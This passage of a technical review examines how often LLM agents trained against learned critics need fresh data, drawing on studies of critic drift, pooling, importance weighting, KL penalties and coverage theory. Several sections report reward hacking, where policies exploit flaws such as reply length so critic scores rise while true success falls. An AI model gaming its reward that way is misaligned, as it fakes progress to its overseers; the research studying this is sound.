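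Across 25,600 answers from the changing policy, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true success rate, with no sign of growing error. The policy's accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost matching the 76.9% reached by training on the correct answers. This was a single training run with one small policy, but it shows that a frozen judge can remain useful while a policy improves noticeably.

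The calibration method probably doesn't explain the stability. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested a judge that used the same language model but read its probabilities in the usual way. Its scores were 0.09 to 0.13 too low, about twice as far off as the calibrated judge's, but they didn't get steadily worse either.

The judge had never trained on this policy's answers, so its accuracy didn't depend on recent data from the policy. It was about 15 times the policy's size and could often identify correct answers from their text. A sales critic can't do this, because the text of a reply doesn't contain the customer's decision.

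Calibration failed when the problems changed. In another experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained the policy only on problems that it usually got wrong. The judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The judge still ranked answers well, with an AUC of 0.89. A sales critic could similarly overestimate the chance of a sale if a firm moved into a market where far fewer enquiries lead to one.

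### Why the results differ

The maths experiments had checkable answers, fairly short training runs and modest changes in the policy, and any of these might explain why their models held up. Reply length gives a rough common measure of how much each policy changed:

| Run | Training steps | Change in reply length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiliński and colleagues, frozen, after imitation | 1,250 | +158% | Policy got worse |
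| Li and colleagues, with threshold | 310 to 378 | Within 13% | Ranking held, calibration drifted |
| Li and colleagues, raw score | First 100 | −73% | Score rose far above true success |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor, full problem set | 100 | +26% | Calibration held |

**Checkable answers** help keep a critic reliable, because what counts as correct doesn't change with the policy, the annotators or the season. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge was less reliable on computer code, which it had to check by reading rather than running, than on maths. Of the answers it scored above 0.9, 87% were right in maths and 74% in code. But checkable answers don't guarantee a reliable critic, since Li and colleagues' failed runs also used maths problems with definite answers.

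Short runs explain less of these results than they seem to. The raw-score run failed within 100 steps, while the runs with a threshold lasted more than 300. Wiliński and colleagues' frozen runs without the length feature also did well after 1,250 steps. Run length can still matter in particular cases. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to correct faulty reward functions, then trained new policies on them. The corrected rewards generally still worked in longer runs, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task the policy got worse when it trained for many more steps than the correction had been fitted on.

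**Small policy changes** fit the results best. The runs with the largest changes in length failed, while those with modest changes mostly didn't. But the large changes in the failed runs were themselves the result of a flaw in the reward. The policy changed so much because it was exploiting that flaw, and it then produced replies the critic had never learned to judge. The direction of the change also matters. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment, the policy trained on the correct answers also began to write longer solutions, by almost the same amount, so the extra length was part of a real improvement.

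The best explanation for how quickly a frozen model goes out of date is therefore whether it has an error that the policy can easily exploit. Removing the length feature or adding a threshold made a frozen model much safer without any new data. Similarly, *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found that, for agents in simulated environments, freezing the reward model worked when the initial data already captured the true reward but led to exploitation and collapse when it didn't.

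Critics for multi-turn agents are more exposed to this problem, because they often learn from few examples and can't check the answer. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) trained such a critic on 10,000 trajectories and then trained an agent against it. The agent's score from the critic kept rising, but its success rate peaked and then fell. IterPO trains its critic on only 400 conversations per round, though its short simulated tasks may be easier to learn. A live sales critic would face noisier outcomes and changing customers, so Meta's results are probably a better guide than the maths experiments to how quickly that critic would go out of date.

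### How often to refit, and how to tell

More frequent refitting isn't always better. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) updated a reward model continually while a 1-billion-parameter policy trained against it. With simple updates, the reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Adding a balancing scheme kept the updates stable and gave better results than the frozen model.

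*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) retrains the reward model after a fixed number of policy updates, because retraining after every update would take too much computation. Each time, it reweights old comparisons to match the new policy. Letting the policy finish improving against the current reward model before each retraining worked well. This is encouraging for firms that can't run short rounds, although the best interval will depend on how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

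A refitted critic also needs a new threshold. In a single training run by Li and colleagues, the critic's pooled AUC rose slightly between steps 200 and 300, from 0.923 to 0.930, while its best threshold rose from 0.46 to 1.08. A firm that kept the old threshold after such an update would count too many replies as good.

A firm can measure how quickly its critic goes out of date by testing the old critic on each new batch before retraining. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute for this test. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on prompts like those used in training predicted how well it would train a policy much better than its accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 did.

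A few hundred new conversations are enough to check whether a critic's scores are too high or too low on average. If about half of 400 new conversations end in a sale, the standard error of the success rate is 2.5 percentage points, so an average error of 10 points is easy to detect.

Ranking is much harder to check, because each customer sees only one reply, so the firm never learns how the alternative would have done. The firm could have the agent draft two replies at one chosen point in each conversation, then randomly send either the one the critic prefers or the other. If the critic's choices raise the sales rate from 50% to 55%, confirming this takes about 1,570 conversations in each group. That is nearly eight times as many as an IterPO round collects, so a firm with few customers may see that its critic's forecasts are wrong long before it can tell whether the critic still chooses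 better replies.

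## Does repeating the loop keep improving the agent?

In most published tests, the first two or three rounds bring most of the improvement. Later rounds add less, and some make the agent worse. Nearly all of these tests use simulated users or automatic checks, and few separate the benefit of fresh data from that of more data and more training.

### IterPO in six negotiation games

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO in six games, including Craigslist selling and Deal or No Deal. In the other four, the agent split a sum of money (Ultimatum), divided camping supplies (CaSiNo), negotiated a job offer (Job Interview) or settled five points of a joint project (Alliance). The agent was Qwen 2.5 7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and the untrained version of the same model played the other side. In each of four rounds, the current agent held 400 conversations, four in each of 100 scenarios.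 Jiang and colleagues ran each experiment with three random seeds and measured the discounted return on 100 scenarios the agent had not trained on.

The table compares IterPO with the original model, with the version of IterPO that counts only immediate rewards, and with KTO. KTO has no critic. It makes all of the agent's replies more likely if the conversation ended in a deal, and less likely if it didn't.

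| Game | Original model | Immediate reward only | KTO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

IterPO improved on the original model in every game and beat all the other methods in five of the six. Its agents reached deals sooner and on better terms. In one Deal or No Deal scenario, the original agent and its partner exchanged preferences and a proposal, then kept repeating score calculations and had no deal after 11 turns. After four rounds of training, the agent asked what the partner wanted, immediately proposed a matching split, and closed the deal in four turns with 8 of the 10 possible points.

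In CaSiNo, KTO beat IterPO by 0.54 to 0.45. This may be because CaSiNo had the most failed negotiations. Only 66% of the original model's conversations ended in a deal, and four rounds of IterPO raised this to 76%. KTO trains directly on whether there was a deal, which probably matters more in this game than the exact terms. The gap was wider with a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, which started with a return of 0.02 in CaSiNo. IterPO raised it to 0.06 and KTO to 0.23. When nearly every conversation has a return of 0, IterPO's critic has almost nothing to learn from. In such cases, Jiang and colleagues suggest better prompting or some supervised training before the first round.

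The benefit of later rounds varied between games. In Craigslist, the share of conversations ending in a deal rose from 82.5% to 98.4% after one round, then stayed about the same. In Job Interview, it kept rising, from 84% to 91%, 94%, 95% and 98%.

### Keeping the best version

The returns in the table come from each method's best round, which Jiang and colleagues chose by its return on the training scenarios. They argue that a firm could likewise keep the best version so far instead of automatically using the latest.

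The choice of round matters most in Alliance. IterPO's return on new scenarios fell from 0.65 in its best round to 0.51 after the fourth, hardly better than the original model's 0.48 and worse than KTO's 0.60. If every method had to use its final version, IterPO would lead in four games instead of five. Its return on the training scenarios fell much less, from 0.71 to 0.66, so a developer watching only those would have missed most of the decline. The immediate-reward version's return also fell in Deal or No Deal, from 0.58 in its best round to 0.36 after the fourth.

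A firm with real customers can't identify its best version so easily. Suppose it tests five versions on 400 customers each, and all five have a true sales rate of 50%. Each measured rate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so the highest of the five will be about 53% on average. The firm would then think the luckiest version was better than the others. It should test the apparent winner again, alongside the latest version, because customers may have changed between rounds.

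### Fresh data or more data?

By the end of the fourth round, IterPO has used 1,600 conversations and trained the policy four times. Its gains could come from more data, more training, or data from the latest policy. Comparing IterPO with the other methods doesn't separate these explanations, because those methods also collected a new batch in every round.

Jiang and colleagues' results support the whole IterPO procedure but don't show how much of the gain comes from fresh data. Measuring that would require two further runs, which they didn't do. One would keep the first critic and train the policy against it for as long as IterPO trains in four rounds. The other would collect all 1,600 conversations from the original model at once, fit a single critic to them, and train the policy against that critic.

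*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) comes closer, in a study of single replies. It ran four rounds of collecting preferences, training a reward model and training a policy. In each round, the latest policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better one in place of human raters. That model's scores were also treated as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most of the trained reward models had 70 million.

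In the first iteration, the policy's true score rose and then collapsed, falling below zero once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural.) This is a very large change, because the replies had at most 256 tokens, so 200 nats averages at least 0.78 per token, more than three times the shift from 60/40 to 90/10 in the kitchen example. By the fourth iteration, the true score stayed positive even that far from the original policy.

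One version of the experiment shows what fresh data contributed. Each reward model trained only on the newest comparisons, and each policy started again from the original model, so the first and fourth iterations had the same amount of data, starting point and number of training steps. They differed mainly in which policy had written the replies being compared, yet only the first iteration collapsed. This is probably because the later comparisons included the kinds of bad reply that the first reward model had overrated, with labels showing that they were bad.

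This is good evidence that fresh data helps in itself, and it agrees with Bai and colleagues' test, which used human raters and equal numbers of comparisons. But Wolf and colleagues' labeller was consistent, whereas a sales critic learns from a few hundred outcomes that depend heavily on luck, so new data could fix the critic's errors much more slowly.

The gains also faded, and most methods improved little after the third iteration. As the reward models came to agree better with the large model, they had fewer errors left to correct. Some over-optimisation remained after the fourth iteration with every method Wolf and colleagues used.

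### When to keep old data

Wolf and colleagues got better results when they trained each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far than when they used only the newest 1,000, especially between 50 and 200 nats. This was the best method they tested. Part of the advantage came from having more data. When they kept the total fixed and sampled from all iterations, the results were only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. Averaging the reward models from different iterations worked less well than pooling their data, although with 160-million-parameter reward models some ways of combining them came close. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also mixed all past data in each of its three iterations, but did not test using only the newest data.

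IterPO instead fits each critic only to the newest batch. The two choices are compatible because the labels mean different things. A rater's preference between two replies doesn't depend on which policy wrote them or what any policy would write next, so a preference label stays valid as long as the raters keep the same standards. A Monte Carlo return depends on the version of the agent that finished the conversation, so it goes out of date when the agent's later replies change.

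The home-visit example shows how pooling such labels can mislead. Better follow-ups raised the success rate of offering a visit from 10% to 40%, and that of the kitchen question from 15% to 20%. Suppose version 1 has these follow-ups but rarely offers the visit. Each version has 400 conversations:

| Data | Home visit | Kitchen question |
|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | 36 sales from 360 (10%) | 6 sales from 40 (15%) |
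| Version 1 | 16 sales from 40 (40%) | 72 sales from 360 (20%) |
| Both together | 52 sales from 400 (13%) | 78 sales from 400 (19.5%) |

A critic fitted to all 800 conversations would prefer the kitchen question. One fitted to version 1's conversations alone would correctly prefer the visit.

Old returns are still useful if the agent has changed only a little. Suppose a reply that sells about half the time appears in 40 new conversations and 120 old ones. The new conversations alone give a standard error of about 0.08. Pooling all 160 halves this to 0.04 but adds a bias equal to three quarters of the change in the reply's value. If the value has changed by 0.02, the typical error with pooling is about 0.043. If it has changed by 0.10, the error is about 0.085, slightly worse than with the new conversations alone. A firm could therefore keep or down-weight the previous version's data after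 a small update and drop it after a large one. Jiang and colleagues never compared pooled with newest-only returns, so their results don't show that discarding all old returns, as IterPO does, is the better choice.

TD methods avoid much of this problem, so they can pool batches more safely. The version of *ArCHer* in Jiang and colleagues' experiments kept every earlier batch and sampled from all of them. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* also trained its Q-function on pooled data, using TD labels.

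### Where to restart the policy

A developer must also decide which policy to start from in each round. Starting from the latest version keeps earlier gains, but also any unwanted behavior it has learned. Going back to the original model removes both, so training with the new critic has to reproduce the earlier gains.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original model was safer than continuing from the latest policy. The continued policy over-optimised again in the second iteration and didn't recover. Its average true score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth iterations, even though the reward models were retrained on new comparisons. Restarted policies, with the same rule for sampling old comparisons, improved each time. Wolf and colleagues attributed part of the failure to the long training, which had made the policy's replies less varied. If a policy almost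 always writes the same bad reply, it produces few better ones for a good reward model to reinforce.

They also tried a compromise that starts each iteration from a weighted average of two sets of model weights:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}$$

Here $\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}$ is where the previous iteration began, $\theta_{k-1}$ is where it ended, and $\eta$ sets how much of the change to keep. With $\eta = 1$ this is the same as continuing from the latest policy. Results with this compromise improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward models, but it couldn't recover the runs that had gone most badly wrong.

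Restarting is harder if the critic learns only from the latest version's conversations, because it then has poor coverage of the original model's replies, which a restarted policy writes first. Pooled data solves this by including those replies. The choice between restarting and continuing therefore depends partly on the critic's data. Preference labels can be pooled, which makes it easier to restart. A critic fitted to the newest returns, like IterPO's, is better suited to continuing from the latest version, and the firm then needs to save earlier versions in case a round goes wrong.

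Restarting also limits how much the agent can change, since each policy gets only one round's training. This matters little if a single round is enough to reach most of the available gain, but it is a serious drawback if the agent has to build up a skill gradually.

### Learning from successes alone

Some developers skip the critic. They keep the interactions that succeeded and train the agent to imitate them, a method called filtered imitation. If the agent learns to copy the successful replies exactly, its new probabilities are

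$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)}{V^{\pi}(s)},$$

where the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there is no discount. A reply that succeeds twice as often as another becomes twice as common relative to it. The average of $Q^{\pi}$ over the agent's replies then rises by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a \sim \pi}\big(Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)}{V^{\pi}(s)}.$$

This is never negative, so filtering meets the condition of the policy improvement theorem without an estimate of $Q^{\pi}$. But the gain can be small. If an agent sends two replies equally often and they succeed 50% and 60% of the time, one round of filtering raises its average from 55% to only 55.5%. An accurate critic would let it switch to the better reply at once and reach 60%. Filtering works faster when success is rare and the replies' success rates differ by a large factor. With success rates of 1% and 5%, one round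 raises the average from 3% to 4.3%.

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, tested filtering on tasks where success was rare. They gave Qwen3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains: rearranging stacks of blocks (Blocksworld), scheduling Mars rovers (Rovers) and pushing boxes through a maze (Sokoban). A program checked each plan. The next generation trained on correct solutions from all earlier generations, with only the shortest plan kept for each problem. Averaged over three runs, the number of problems solved was:

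| Generation | Blocksworld | Rovers | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.0 | 41.0 | 32.6 |
| 1 | 109.6 | 131.0 | 58.0 |
| 2 | 132.0 | 201.0 | 72.6 |
| 3 | 148.6 | 206.6 | 80.0 |
| 4 | 142.0 | 192.3 | 93.7 |
| 5 | 154.0 | 205.6 | 96.6 |

Performance at least doubled in all three domains, but progress slowed after two or three generations. In Rovers, the number of solved problems rose by 160 over the first two generations and by fewer than five over the next three. Filtering the training data was important. When Corrêa and colleagues trained on unfiltered solutions in Blocksworld, the fifth generation solved only 79 problems, even though it had 4,017 training examples instead of 356.

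Each generation was tested on the same problems that supplied its training data, so the agent might have been memorising answers, but the number of examples suggests it wasn't. There were 356 examples, one per problem, so earlier generations had solved at least 356 different problems between them, yet the fifth generation solved only 154 in one attempt at each. Many of the earlier successes were probably lucky. The agent did become more reliable, as the number of Blocksworld problems it solved in all three runs rose from 5 to 38. Later generations also found longer plans than the original model had.

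This study also restarts with pooled data. Its main text describes each generation as a further-trained version of the last, but the experimental details specify that each one started from the original model.

Filtering did much worse in Jiang and colleagues' negotiation games than on the planning problems. Imitating the conversations that ended in a deal raised the return in Craigslist from 0.36 to 0.41, but made no difference in Job Interview. In Deal or No Deal, the return fell from 0.52 to 0.24 by the fourth round. This is probably because the original model reached a deal in 66% to 94% of its training conversations, so filtering removed few of them, and it treated a poor deal the same as a good one. Many sales chats have a low success rate, as the planning problems do, but luck plays a much larger part in making a sale than in producing a correct plan.

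*What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* directly compared filtered imitation with methods that use a Q-function. Its simulated robots started with success rates of 30% to 65% on six tasks and made 200 attempts in each of 10 to 20 rounds. Filtered imitation usually helped at first and then stalled. The Q-function methods did significantly better, probably because they also learned from failures. They also made better use of larger batches, and their lead kept growing on two tasks with longer runs. Gains therefore don't always fade after three rounds, at least when a task leaves plenty of room to improve.

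The robots' results depended heavily on how they used the Q-function. In the successful version, the policy learned only by imitation and proposed several actions, and the robot took the one with the highest $Q$. When the researchers instead trained the policy to favour logged actions with high scores, it started out better on nearly every task but didn't improve over the rounds on any of them. An LLM agent could copy the successful version by drafting several replies to every message and sending the one the critic scores highest, though the extra drafts would take more compute. IterPO uses neither approach, since it trains the policy on newly written drafts, so we can't judge its policy training from this result.

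The researchers also tried their method on a real robot that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook. Three rounds of 30 attempts improved its success rate by 30%. They compared this with keeping the original policy and using a Q-function, trained on 90 attempts all at once, to choose among the actions it proposed. That did worst of all the methods. It resembles the missing IterPO run in which all the data come at once, but its policy also didn't train on new attempts, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

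### Exploring on purpose

Repeating the loop rarely uncovers underrated replies unless the developer makes the agent explore. The robotics researchers did this by adding a little random movement that changed smoothly over time. This improved results at every batch size they tried and barely affected the success rate during data collection. Random changes to a sentence would do much more harm, so a language model needs another way to vary its replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the tone and length at random, but they haven't tested this.

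In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) tested the effect of deploying deliberately varied policies in a simulated industrial plant. Each round, they deployed ten policies, all subject to safety limits. Training rewarded nine of them for behaving differently from one another. The tenth aimed only for low costs within the limits, and its performance was used to judge the method. The starting data had an average cost of 216.5. After four rounds, the cost was 182.7 with this variety and 188.9 without it (standard errors 1.2 and 4.8), so the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment with looser safety limits, the cost after three rounds was 194.0 with variety and 196.8 without it. The clearer benefit of variety was that results differed less between repetitions.

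These figures leave out the downside of exploring because they describe only the policy that didn't explore. A firm would also have the other nine policies talking to customers.

The renovation firm's fixed-price offer shows how many sales a firm can lose by testing low-scoring messages. The firm's best known closing message sells 60% of the time, and the critic scores the offer at 0.40. About 150 conversations with each message would be enough to tell whether the offer really sells 75% of the time. If the critic's score is right, the firm loses about 30 sales during the test. If the offer does sell 75% of the time, the firm gains 60 sales in every later round of 400 conversations. But the developer doesn't know in advance which low-scoring message is the good one. If there is one among 20, and the other 19 sell 40% of the time, testing them all loses about 550 sales, which take more than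 nine rounds to recover. It makes more sense to test replies with uncertain critic scores, or replies that experienced salespeople recommend, than to choose replies at random.

Exploration also makes Monte Carlo labels harder to interpret. Suppose the kitchen question leads to a sale 30% of the time when the usual agent continues. In exploratory conversations, the agent writes long messages full of emoji, some customers lose patience, and only 20% buy. A critic trained on these returns would value the kitchen question at 0.20, even though the drop came from the other messages. Correcting this requires off-policy evaluation, which can, for example, give more weight to conversations whose later replies the usual agent would also have written.

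A developer can avoid most of the correction by exploring in only one reply per conversation. The agent picks a turn at random in advance, writes an unusual reply at that turn, and then goes back to its usual policy, so the return is a valid label for the unusual reply and all later ones. The labels on earlier replies are misleading, and the developer can drop them. In a conversation with five replies, this loses two labels on average. If a conversation ends before the chosen turn, the developer has to drop all its labels. Otherwise the early replies would keep labels only from short conversations, which may be the ones where customers bought quickly or left at once.

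Preference labels make exploration even simpler, because a rater can judge an unusual reply without anyone continuing the conversation. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* takes advantage of this in each round by having two policies write one reply each for every comparison. The label is valid whichever policy the developer trains next. But it shows only which reply the rater prefers, so a firm that wants to know whether an unusual message leads to a sale ten turns later has to send it to customers.

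## Can anything replace a new round of data?

A new round takes weeks, and the firm can lose sales if the new version is worse. It might therefore try to learn more from the logs it already has, or get feedback from sources other than its customers. Both can reduce how often it needs a new round, but neither shows how real customers would react to a reply they have never received.

### Reweighting old replies

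A developer can make version 0's logs represent version 1 by weighting each logged reply by its new probability divided by its old one. This is called importance weighting. For any quantity $f(a)$, such as the average outcome after reply $a$ or the critic's error on it,

$$\sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,f(a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,w(a)\,f(a), \qquad w(a) = \frac{\pi'(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The right side is an average over version 0's replies, so the developer can estimate it from version 0's logs. In the renovation example, version 0 splits its replies 60/40 between the kitchen question and the bland one, and version 1 splits them 90/10. The weights are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. With success rates of 0.30 and 0.18, the weighted average is 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.18 = 0.288. This is version 1's value, calculated without any conversations from version 1.

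*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses such weights to retrain a reward model. Each comparison involves two replies, so its weight is the product of their two ratios. Reweighting makes the reward model more accurate on replies the current policy tends to write, at the expense of accuracy on those common under the old policy. A reward model that could fit every reply well would gain much less from reweighting.

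The main experiment trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. An 8-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters in labelling about 278,000 pairs of summaries and judging the results. With PPO and a frozen reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. Retraining the reward model twice with weights raised this to 73.6%, averaged over three runs. This needed no new labels and only 19% more computing time. On a chatbot task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 66.1% to 69.5%.

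The weights probably explain only part of these gains. To keep them stable, the researchers limited each weight to 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001, so a pair of summaries that was 1,000 times as likely under the new policy counted only about 0.2% more. The researchers also changed the KL penalty at each retraining to measure the distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a test with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, about two thirds of the improvement from the full method, which reached 71.7%.

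### Why reweighting breaks down

For a whole conversation with $n$ replies, the weight is a product over turns:

$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \frac{\pi'(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

The customer's reactions have the same probabilities whichever version of the agent is talking, so they cancel in the probability ratios, and the developer needs no model of the customer. However, the products of these ratios vary so much that a few conversations get huge weights and most get almost no weight.

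The average weight is 1, so $N$ weighted conversations provide about as much information as $N/\mathbb{E}[W^2]$ ordinary ones. For the shift from 60/40 to 90/10, the squared weight averages 0.6 × 1.5² + 0.4 × 0.25² = 1.375, so 400 one-reply conversations provide about as much information as 291 ordinary ones. If a conversation has ten independent turns and each turn's squared weight averages 1.5, the squared weight of the whole conversation averages $1.5^{10} \approx 57.7$, and 400 such conversations provide about as much information as 7 ordinary ones.

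A single long reply can have the same effect, because its probability is a product over tokens. If the squared ratio averages 1.05 for each of 100 independent tokens, it averages about 131 for the whole reply. Developers therefore flatten the weights, which brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove. Old data remain most useful for the last few turns, because the label on a reply needs correcting only for the replies after it.

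Weighting also can't make up for a reply that is missing from the logs, as reply C showed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that language models give every reply some probability, so the weights always exist in theory. In practice, a reply can still be too rare to appear in the logs. Suppose version 0 sends the pushy reply C 0.02% of the time and version 1 sends it 80% of the time, which gives C a weight of 4,000. There is a 92% chance that 400 conversations contain no example of C, in which case the weighted estimate leaves C out. If C appears once, that customer's decision counts 4,000 times.

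The developer must also know how likely version 0 was to write each logged reply. If staff edited some of the assistant's suggestions before sending them, nobody knows those probabilities.

### Staying close to the old policy

Another option is to limit how far the policy can move from the replies the critic knows. If training maximises the critic's score minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is

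$$\pi'(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi(a \mid s)\,e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)/\beta},$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose version 0 sends a reply 0.1% of the time, and the critic scores it 0.20 above all the others. With $\beta = 0.067$, as in the kitchen example, its probability grows about twentyfold, to 2%. If the critic has overrated the reply, the penalty has prevented a serious mistake. If the score is right, the firm gets only about 2% of the possible improvement. The penalty has the same effect in both cases because it doesn't depend on whether the score is right.

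The first part of a step gives the most gain per unit of KL divergence. In the kitchen example, moving from 60/40 to 75/25 gives half the gain of moving to 90/10, but the KL divergence is only 0.05 instead of 0.23. Small steps therefore suit a firm that collects new data often. A firm that has stopped collecting data must either give up the rest of the gain or rely more heavily on its old critic.

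Moving the penalty's reference point to the latest policy, which worked well in the summarisation experiment, gradually removes the protection. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show what happens if the scores stay the same for $K$ rounds and each round's penalty refers to the policy before it:

$$\pi_K(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,e^{K\hat{Q}(s,a)/\beta}$$

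This gives the same policy as a single round with a penalty of only $\beta/K$. In a chat experiment, a method that worked this way reached a win rate of 43.8% in its third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A corrected version was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them, but they fit the prediction. Moving the reference is safest when the critic has become accurate around the new policy, and the most direct way to make it accurate there is to collect fresh data.

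### What coverage theory guarantees

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) work out how much coverage different training methods need. Global coverage means that no policy can make any reply more than $C$ times as likely as the original policy does. Local coverage requires this only of policies within a certain KL divergence of the original. They prove that training against a reward model with a KL penalty needs only local coverage. If the reward model's average squared error on the original policy's replies is $\epsilon$, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable penalised score by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

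For a typical error of 0.05, $\epsilon$ is 0.0025. If we leave out the constant, the possible shortfall is 0.1 when $C$ is 2 and 0.5 when $C$ is 10. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, a guarantee that allows a shortfall of 0.5 is nearly useless.

A limit on KL divergence doesn't ensure that $C$ is small, because KL divergence is an average over replies. Song and colleagues show that the ratio for a single reply can grow exponentially with the permitted KL divergence. For example, if version 0 sends a reply about 4.5 times in a million and version 1 sends it 10% of the time, the reply has become 22,000 times as likely. Yet if the other replies keep their relative frequencies, the KL divergence is only about 0.9. The logs almost certainly don't contain this reply, so a tenth of version 1's messages would depend on a score with no direct evidence behind it.

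Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a reward model, needs global coverage. Because it uses only logged replies, its training doesn't stop probability from moving to replies that nobody has compared. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by having the current policy write new replies and using them to measure and penalise the KL divergence. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this raised the win rate on a summarisation task from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The new replies had no labels, so they only helped measure how far the policy had moved. A KL penalty could use IterPO's drafts in the same way, without involving any customers.

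### Pessimistic scores and ensembles

Pessimism lowers scores only where the critic's estimates are uncertain, whereas a KL penalty discourages every unfamiliar reply, including those the critic scores accurately. In an earlier example, a familiar reply was worth 0.60, and the best of 50 unfamiliar replies scored 0.74 on average but was worth only 0.40. If the developer subtracts two standard deviations of the critic's error, 0.15 each, from every unfamiliar score, the top one falls to about 0.44 and the familiar reply ranks first. But an unfamiliar reply that is worth 0.75 and scored correctly falls to 0.45, so it also ranks below the familiar reply.

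Theory partly supports this caution. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) describes a result showing that offline training can produce a policy that performs comparably to any policy the dataset covers well. The result doesn't extend to better policies that the data don't cover. Song and colleagues add that an existing method with explicit pessimism requires less coverage than theirs, but needs too much computation for language models.

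A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train an ensemble of critics from different random starting points and see how much their scores differ. This would take little extra compute with IterPO, because several small value heads could share one frozen model. However, the heads would also all miss whatever that model fails to represent. If the critics all extrapolated along the same line, they would each give reply C 0.80, and their agreement would make the score look reliable. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly notes that ensembles make reward models more accurate but don't directly address the change in the policy's replies. In Wolf and colleagues' iterated experiments, pooling the data usually worked better than averaging the reward models.

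A firm that won't collect more data should be pessimistic and avoid replies with high but uncertain scores, but if another round is coming, those may be the replies most worth testing. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) accordingly has offline and online versions of its training objective, which deal with over-optimisation in seemingly opposite ways.

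### How much a new round adds

Kim and colleagues compare fixed data with fresh data in theory. Let $C$ now measure how poorly the original policy covers the best policy's replies, let $R$ be a limit on how far apart the two policies are, and let $\epsilon$ be the error the developer will accept. A method that uses only comparisons between the original policy's replies needs on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ of them in the worst case. Collecting fresh comparisons in rounds takes about $\ln(R/\epsilon)$ batches, each at least as large as the larger of $C$ and $R^2/\epsilon^2$. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the fixed-data method needs 25,000 comparisons and working in rounds needs about 3,200. The formulas show how the requirements grow, but they leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate how much data a firm would need.

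Rounds help because the first batch only has to move the policy in roughly the right direction. The new policy sends good replies more often, so the next batch contains more information about them. But if the batches are much smaller than $C$, the theory doesn't guarantee that this process starts. The proof also concerns preferences between single replies, so a firm with 400 noisy sales conversations per round can't assume its batches are large enough.

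The experiments support the theory. On a summarisation task, Kim and colleagues compared five rounds of fresh replies with five passes over the first round's replies. Fresh data brought clear gains, while the run on old data soon stopped improving and got worse after the first pass. On general chat, the win rate was 45.4% after three fresh rounds and 41.3% after three passes over fixed data. A reward model labelled all the new replies, so fresh data required only computing time. In a live product, people would have had to provide that feedback.

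Kim and colleagues also prove that two rounds can be enough if half of each batch comes from a set of replies chosen in advance to cover all the features that matter. They didn't test this in their experiments. This method would reduce the number of rounds a firm needs, but people would still have to respond to the chosen replies.

### Simulated users

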